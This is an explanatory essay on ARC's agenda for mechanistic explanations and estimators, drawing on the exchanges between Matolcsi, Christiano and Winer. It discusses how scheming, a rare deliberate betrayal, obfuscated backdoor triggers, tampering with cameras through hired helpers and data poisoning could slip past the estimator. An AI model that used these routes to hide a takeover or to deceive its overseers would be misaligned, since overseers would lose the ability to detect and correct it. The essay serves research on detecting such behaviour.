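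A network's behaviour has endless unimportant details, so Christiano changes how the work of explaining "everything" is divided between the explanation and the estimator. ARC used to imagine an estimator G(X|π), which estimates a quantity X given an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X|π), where m is the compute the estimator can spend on X. The explanation π covers the structure the network has learned. Unstructured details stay out of π, and the estimator captures more of them as m grows. If X has no special structure, as with the random networks ARC has studied under the matching sampling principle, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to find a single π with roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer any typical question about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

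In the earlier example of a circuit that depends on only ten of its 100 input bits, the explanation identifies those ten bits. It leaves out the fact that the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, because ARC counts that as unexplainable randomness. The estimator has to find the percentage by checking combinations, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether it is important enough to explain. If there is time to check only 512 combinations, the estimator treats the rest as evenly split. Its typical error is then about one percentage point, compared with about two for 512 random samples. Checking all 1,024 combinations eliminates the error.

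Nobody has to choose π with a particular danger in mind either, because people can specify the danger in the question they ask the estimator. If someone asked for a chess model's chance of winning a certain game, the answer should be lower when the model isn't trying to win, because π has to include the mechanism by which trying leads to winning. The estimator would never output that the model isn't trying. To catch an attempted takeover, people could ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. The estimate should jump when the attempt begins, unless the model can take over without investigators noticing.

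### Whether the difficulty has moved

Christiano concludes that explaining a computation doesn't require anything like capacity allocation, although ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to learn. He also grants that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps. This seems right, because ARC no longer has to judge which facts about a computation to explain, but it has to find an explanation of all the learned structure. Finding explanations already looked like the main technical risk in 2022, when the agenda was less ambitious.

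The gravity example becomes easier in one way, since π only has to describe the network's structure and isn't rewarded for adding a theory that the network doesn't use. But a similar problem can arise in chess. A network can learn from many games that queens are valuable without deriving this from the rules, much as Matolcsi's model learned that apples fall. ARC now wants to deduce how losing a queen affects the result, so it may have to supply a reason that the network doesn't contain. ARC expects a method for predicting chess games to be no more complex than the rules of chess, but it has yet to work out even the case where both players move at random. More generally, *Returning to ARC* makes the bold conjecture that for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra compute than those from the best empirical method. If the conjecture is false, ARC could again struggle to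 explain something that the model learned easily.

The search for π also still has a compute limit, even if ARC now accepts one as large as the compute used for training. What the search finds first matters only if π ends up incomplete, but then it matters a great deal, because the missing part could be the scheming. The estimator might then treat a rare, deliberate betrayal as unstructured detail and report a low risk. ARC has only partly explained even one of AlgZoo's tiny networks, so it has no grounds yet for assuming that π will be complete.

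Much also depends on whether ARC can separate structure from detail. ARC's Mike Winer describes a current best guess at how to do this, based on data compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string has a very high complexity, although "it's random" describes everything important about it. A related measure, sophistication, leaves out the random part. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. Such an explanation would describe a set of networks in which the trained network is typical, and ARC could then analyse the trained network much as it analyses random ones.

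Winer's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines the whole network. Running that program repeats the training, so Winer suggests that π might add a longer program that runs faster, then a still longer and faster one, and so on. This would provide the kind of criterion Matolcsi found missing, one that separates structure from detail without anyone having to judge what is important. But nobody can compute either measure without limiting how long the programs may run, and Winer calls many of ARC's thoughts on this part of the agenda half-baked.

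### Why ARC wants to watch training

Using a single π for all typical questions also reduces the need to convert a pre-training explanation into a more specific one later, which was part of what Matolcsi found daunting. But π then has to account for everything the model learns as training proceeds, starting from the first step.

ARC wants to start this early because a finished network's weights might be scrambled beyond analysis. Winer has in mind a kind of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which of them a piece of scrambled code came from. Combined with other standard tools, this can hide a rare trigger in a program so well that nobody can efficiently tell from the code whether the trigger exists. But someone who watched the trigger being added would know about it.

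Whenever the model learned something new, ARC would add it to π. This could be a scientific fact, for example that a certain compound makes refrigerators work better but damages the ozone layer, or a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in Go. If the model's plan for a catastrophe relied on a fact that no human knew, the estimator could still take that fact into account. Some people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that is inherently honest, and Winer thinks that is very loosely correct.

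The argument is about the worst case. It shows that some networks could be impossible to understand from their weights, but not that gradient descent produces such networks. ARC still has some reason to prepare for the worst case, because it plans to train the model to lower its estimated risk, and this rewards any change that makes the estimator miss the danger.

ARC also gives a simpler case in which the finished weights are not enough for an explanation. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. Nothing in the network's structure explains the high average. But someone who observed the training can record in π that the algorithm selected the network for its high average, and the estimator has to accept this without verification.

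This makes Matolcsi's worry about laboratories that keep refining an old base model more serious. If Winer is right, ARC may be unable to recover the missing part of π from that model's weights. But the formal "train and explain" principle gives the explaining algorithm the random seed for the original run, including the starting weights and the random choices of training data. With the same code and data, ARC could still replay the run and build π as it went. The laboratory would need to have kept the seed, code and data, and would have to pay for roughly the original training again, which is not much better than training a new model from scratch.

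## Explaining behaviour that depends on the outside world

Even a complete explanation of a network's weights would leave out things that affect the model's performance. If a model solves problems by writing and running code, its success rate depends partly on the Python interpreter. If it searches Google, the rate depends on what people have put on the internet, and if it talks to people, the rate depends on how they behave. Matolcsi thought this problem was mostly separate from capacity allocation and might need different solutions.

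Dependence on the outside world also complicates the easier problems ARC had set itself. In safe distillation, ARC has to explain why a fast, untrusted model usually agrees with a slow, trusted one. Matolcsi argued that if both can use a search engine or consult people, the reasons for their agreement include facts about how the tools work and what a search returns, so the explanation is no longer a precise mathematical statement.

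### "As much as the model knows"

An explanation derived from a model's weights can't contain everything about the internet or human nature. While Matolcsi was at ARC, the team concluded that the best it could hope for was an explanation containing as much information about them as the weights do. ARC expected this to be enough to prevent camera tampering and deceptive alignment, presumably because a model can't base a deception on information it doesn't have.

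Matolcsi never understood how an explanation that uses only what the model knows fitted with ARC's insistence on explaining what really happens. Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions with a calculator that is wrong 3% of the time, and the model treats every result as correct. If it makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 97%, but the explanation would imply 100%. It would explain why the model expects to be right rather than why it usually is right. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC agreed that it wasn't looking for an explanation of the model's beliefs about its own success. He also found it very unclear what such an explanation would mean, or whether a model necessarily has beliefs about the reasons for its actions.

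### Explanations by goals

Some events are easiest to explain by what somebody wants. Matolcsi expects to find food on the shelves of his local store in the morning because the store employs fairly competent people whose job is to put it there, even though he doesn't know where they buy it or how they transport it. ARC called this a teleological explanation, meaning that a result happens because a competent agent wants it. Matolcsi saw no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents, and he expected ARC's explanation of why the cameras show a diamond to include such steps.

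A single step of this kind can explain too much. One such explanation is that the cameras show a diamond because a very competent AI has the goal of making them show one. This explanation fits both an AI that guards the diamond and one that steals it and fakes the picture, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Forbidding such explanations for the AI itself isn't enough, because the AI might hire people or design another AI to do the job. If ARC explains the result by the helpers' goals, it still can't tell whether the helpers used legitimate means.

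Helpers also weaken ARC's proposed test for tampering, which deletes some of the AI's planned actions and checks whether the cameras then disagree. If the AI plans to pay other people to fake the pictures, carrying out half the plan probably won't leave half the cameras faked. Matolcsi thought ARC might want to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as the step where the hired people tamper with the second camera. But an explanation that mentions only the helpers' goal has no such step to delete. An honest AI's success may also depend on a step such as "gravity is constant", and he had no idea whether deleting it would make the predicted pictures inconsistent.

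Matolcsi was never sure how much of this kind of explanation ARC could allow. He guessed that ARC would again answer that it needs to know only as much as the AI knows, but he didn't see how to turn that into a procedure.

### Two replies in 2025

The reader who suggested making the whole question formal was in effect proposing to remove the outside world from it. Besides his objection about the generative network that would supply the inputs, Matolcsi argued that nobody can reduce an AI's behaviour to formal statements if it sometimes searches the web or talks to people. He also asked what formal statement could replace the model's low loss on real text, which ARC has to explain during pre-training. The reader agreed with both points.

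The ARC researcher who wanted to set empirical regularities aside for a while expected his formal framework to be useful for much the same reason as a complete mechanistic account of a network, even if nobody could say in advance how it would be used. Still, he counted "the whole minefield of empirical regularities" among the objections that concerned him most. He added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all these objections.

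Matolcsi strongly suspected that ARC would need something like a solution to this problem just to explain a diverse range of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, whose inputs don't come from the real world. The researcher conceded the point about realistic applications but didn't address this one. He also explained his doubts about the only exception, LPE with formally defined inputs and catastrophes. The model would still have learned from real data, so ARC would have to explain only the parts relevant to the formal event and hope that those parts didn't themselves depend on regularities.

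### Learning about the world from data

Christiano's 2026 reply to Matolcsi is more definite. He wrote that ARC aims to explain the model's real accuracy, and that the explanation has to include facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives accurate results. ARC would learn these facts from data, using the same flexible representations as ordinary machine learning, and score them by how well they predict intermediate quantities. It would then take the facts as given and deduce the model's behaviour from its weights.

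In the calculator example, ARC would learn from the data that the calculator is right 97% of the time, whatever the model assumes, and deduce an accuracy of 97%. The explanation could then include facts that the model doesn't know. A model learns by gradient descent on its loss, so Christiano argues that if ARC learned everything about the environment that it needs to predict that loss, it would capture at least everything the model could have learned.

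In principle, this resolves the contradiction Matolcsi saw. But ARC can't learn everything, and Christiano accepts that it has to decide how to allocate its limited capacity, though he would like it to learn roughly the same facts as the model. The model might still learn facts that ARC's learned description of the world leaves out. For instance, how data centre staff respond to an alarm may hardly affect a model's training loss but matter a great deal to a model planning a takeover.

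Matolcsi's Python interpreter is easier to deal with than his other examples because it is a program, so ARC can include it in the computation it has to explain. Christiano treats the interpreter as a well-defined computational environment. He thinks that if ARC's plan fails, it will probably fail even in such environments, where the internet and human nature play no part.

### Why "the model is always nice" is not a simple fact

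If ARC can learn facts from data and take them as given, it needs a reason not to take it as given that the model always behaves nicely when asked to. Christiano answers that ARC doesn't have to divide facts into allowed and forbidden ones, because it prefers simpler facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of the model's parameters represents it. By contrast, a statement about how a particular model M behaves on all the data is about as complicated as M itself.

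Matolcsi grants that the data could come from a process that draws an input at random, checks whether M behaves well on it, and draws again if not. M's good behaviour would then be a fact about the data. But no sensible learning system would adopt this hypothesis, because the hypothesis has to contain a whole copy of M. ARC instead wants to derive M's performance from a giant collection of simple facts that correspond very roughly to a subset of M's parameters.

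If someone picks a function f at random and produces pairs of x and f(x), no explanation of the pairs is shorter than f. Christiano thinks models that could be misaligned differ from this case because they have internal machinery for planning, memory and inference. Their behaviour follows from this machinery in a non-trivial way, so he expects ARC to be able to separate out a smaller hypothesis about the data.

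This is a good answer to Matolcsi's worry about the model under examination, and it rules out the worst teleological explanation. ARC has to derive what the guard AI does from its weights, so it can't just assume that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. But ARC can simply learn that the store usually has food in the morning.

The case is harder when the AI uses human helpers. If it pays people to fake the pictures, its instructions come from its own computation, and the only other fact ARC needs is that people usually do what they are paid to do. But if the AI asks only that people make sure the cameras show a diamond, its weights may not determine how people do this.

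Christiano's reply covers a different case, an AI that builds another AI. He agrees with Matolcsi that people would then be uncertain whether the new system was aligned, and adds that the first AI would be uncertain too. ARC hopes to give both human and automated researchers good alignment techniques, but it doesn't promise that an aligned AI will solve this problem, and it aims only to align systems built in the current paradigm. That is a reasonable limit for a research agenda. However, the reply addresses an honest AI that builds a bad successor by mistake, and Matolcsi was also worried about a dishonest AI that delegates its tampering.

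One way to catch such tampering would be to estimate what a later investigation would find. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers a demanding version of this, estimating what people would discover if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answering questions like this would get ARC most of what it wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof" because at some point ARC has to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only the observations. ARC has an old proposal for doing this but hasn't spent much time on it recently, since Christiano expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck.

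### Whether ARC can trust samples of the world

Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so somebody has to measure it from samples. This seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones, and ARC's Mike Winer acknowledges that the idea of a mechanistic estimate becomes even more confusing here. He argues that ARC can learn about the source of the data from samples, but has to analyse the model's internal workings. His reason is that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature that way.

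In Winer's simplest example, the input to a function f is a number x drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a known variance and an unknown mean. The goal is to estimate the average of f(x) from T samples of x. Ordinary sampling runs every sample through f and averages the results. Winer uses the samples only to estimate the mean of x, then calculates the average of f over the bell curve with that mean. The expected squared error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but the constant factor is smaller for Winer's method.

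The gain depends on f. When T is large, the squared error of Winer's method is ρ² times that of ordinary sampling, where ρ is the correlation between x and f(x). If f is a straight line, ρ² is 1 and there is no gain. Suppose instead that f(x) is 1 when x is more than three standard deviations above its true mean, and 0 otherwise. Then f(x) is 1 for about one in 740 inputs, and ρ² is about 1/69. With 1,000 samples, ordinary sampling has a typical error of about 86% of the true rate, and Winer's method has a typical error of about 10%.

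The gain depends on knowing that the distribution is a bell curve. If x instead followed a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance but heavier tails, the event would be about five times as common. Winer's method would then give the wrong answer however many samples it used, while ordinary sampling would eventually give the right one. Winer accepts that ARC probably needs some prior assumptions about the inputs. He also suggests richer assumptions, such as that the inputs come from a generative network with random parameters. This resembles the generator from the 2025 comments, except that ARC would now fit it to samples and wouldn't need to ask why the world produces such data.

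For safety, the assumptions matter most where data are scarce. In Matolcsi's example of untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two prompts with each property, far too few to measure how often all three occur together. ARC would have to estimate that frequency from its learned description of people. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano grants that ARC needs learned hypotheses to describe the real world and that it matters how well they generalise. ARC hopes to rely on such generalisation only in its description of the data, and to analyse the model mechanistically.

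Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data. This exception may be larger than it sounds, because the outside world includes people and AI systems with reasons to mislead, such as Matolcsi's robber and any AI that the guard AI has built.

ARC has tested almost none of this. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC had spent "very little time" thinking concretely about real data. Over the previous few months, Winer said, the subject had gone from a problem ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions, but ARC hadn't got around to them, and they still required too much background to hand over to outside academics. Christiano feels "pretty good" about finding something that works, and says ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational environments. He denies that postponing the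 work on real data is a shell game, because he thinks ARC is working on the hard part first. That order makes sense if he is right about which part is hard, but it delays evidence on the problem Matolcsi feared most.

Matolcsi didn't dispute any of this. He thanked Christiano for the update and wrote that he was no longer "in the loop enough to constructively engage".
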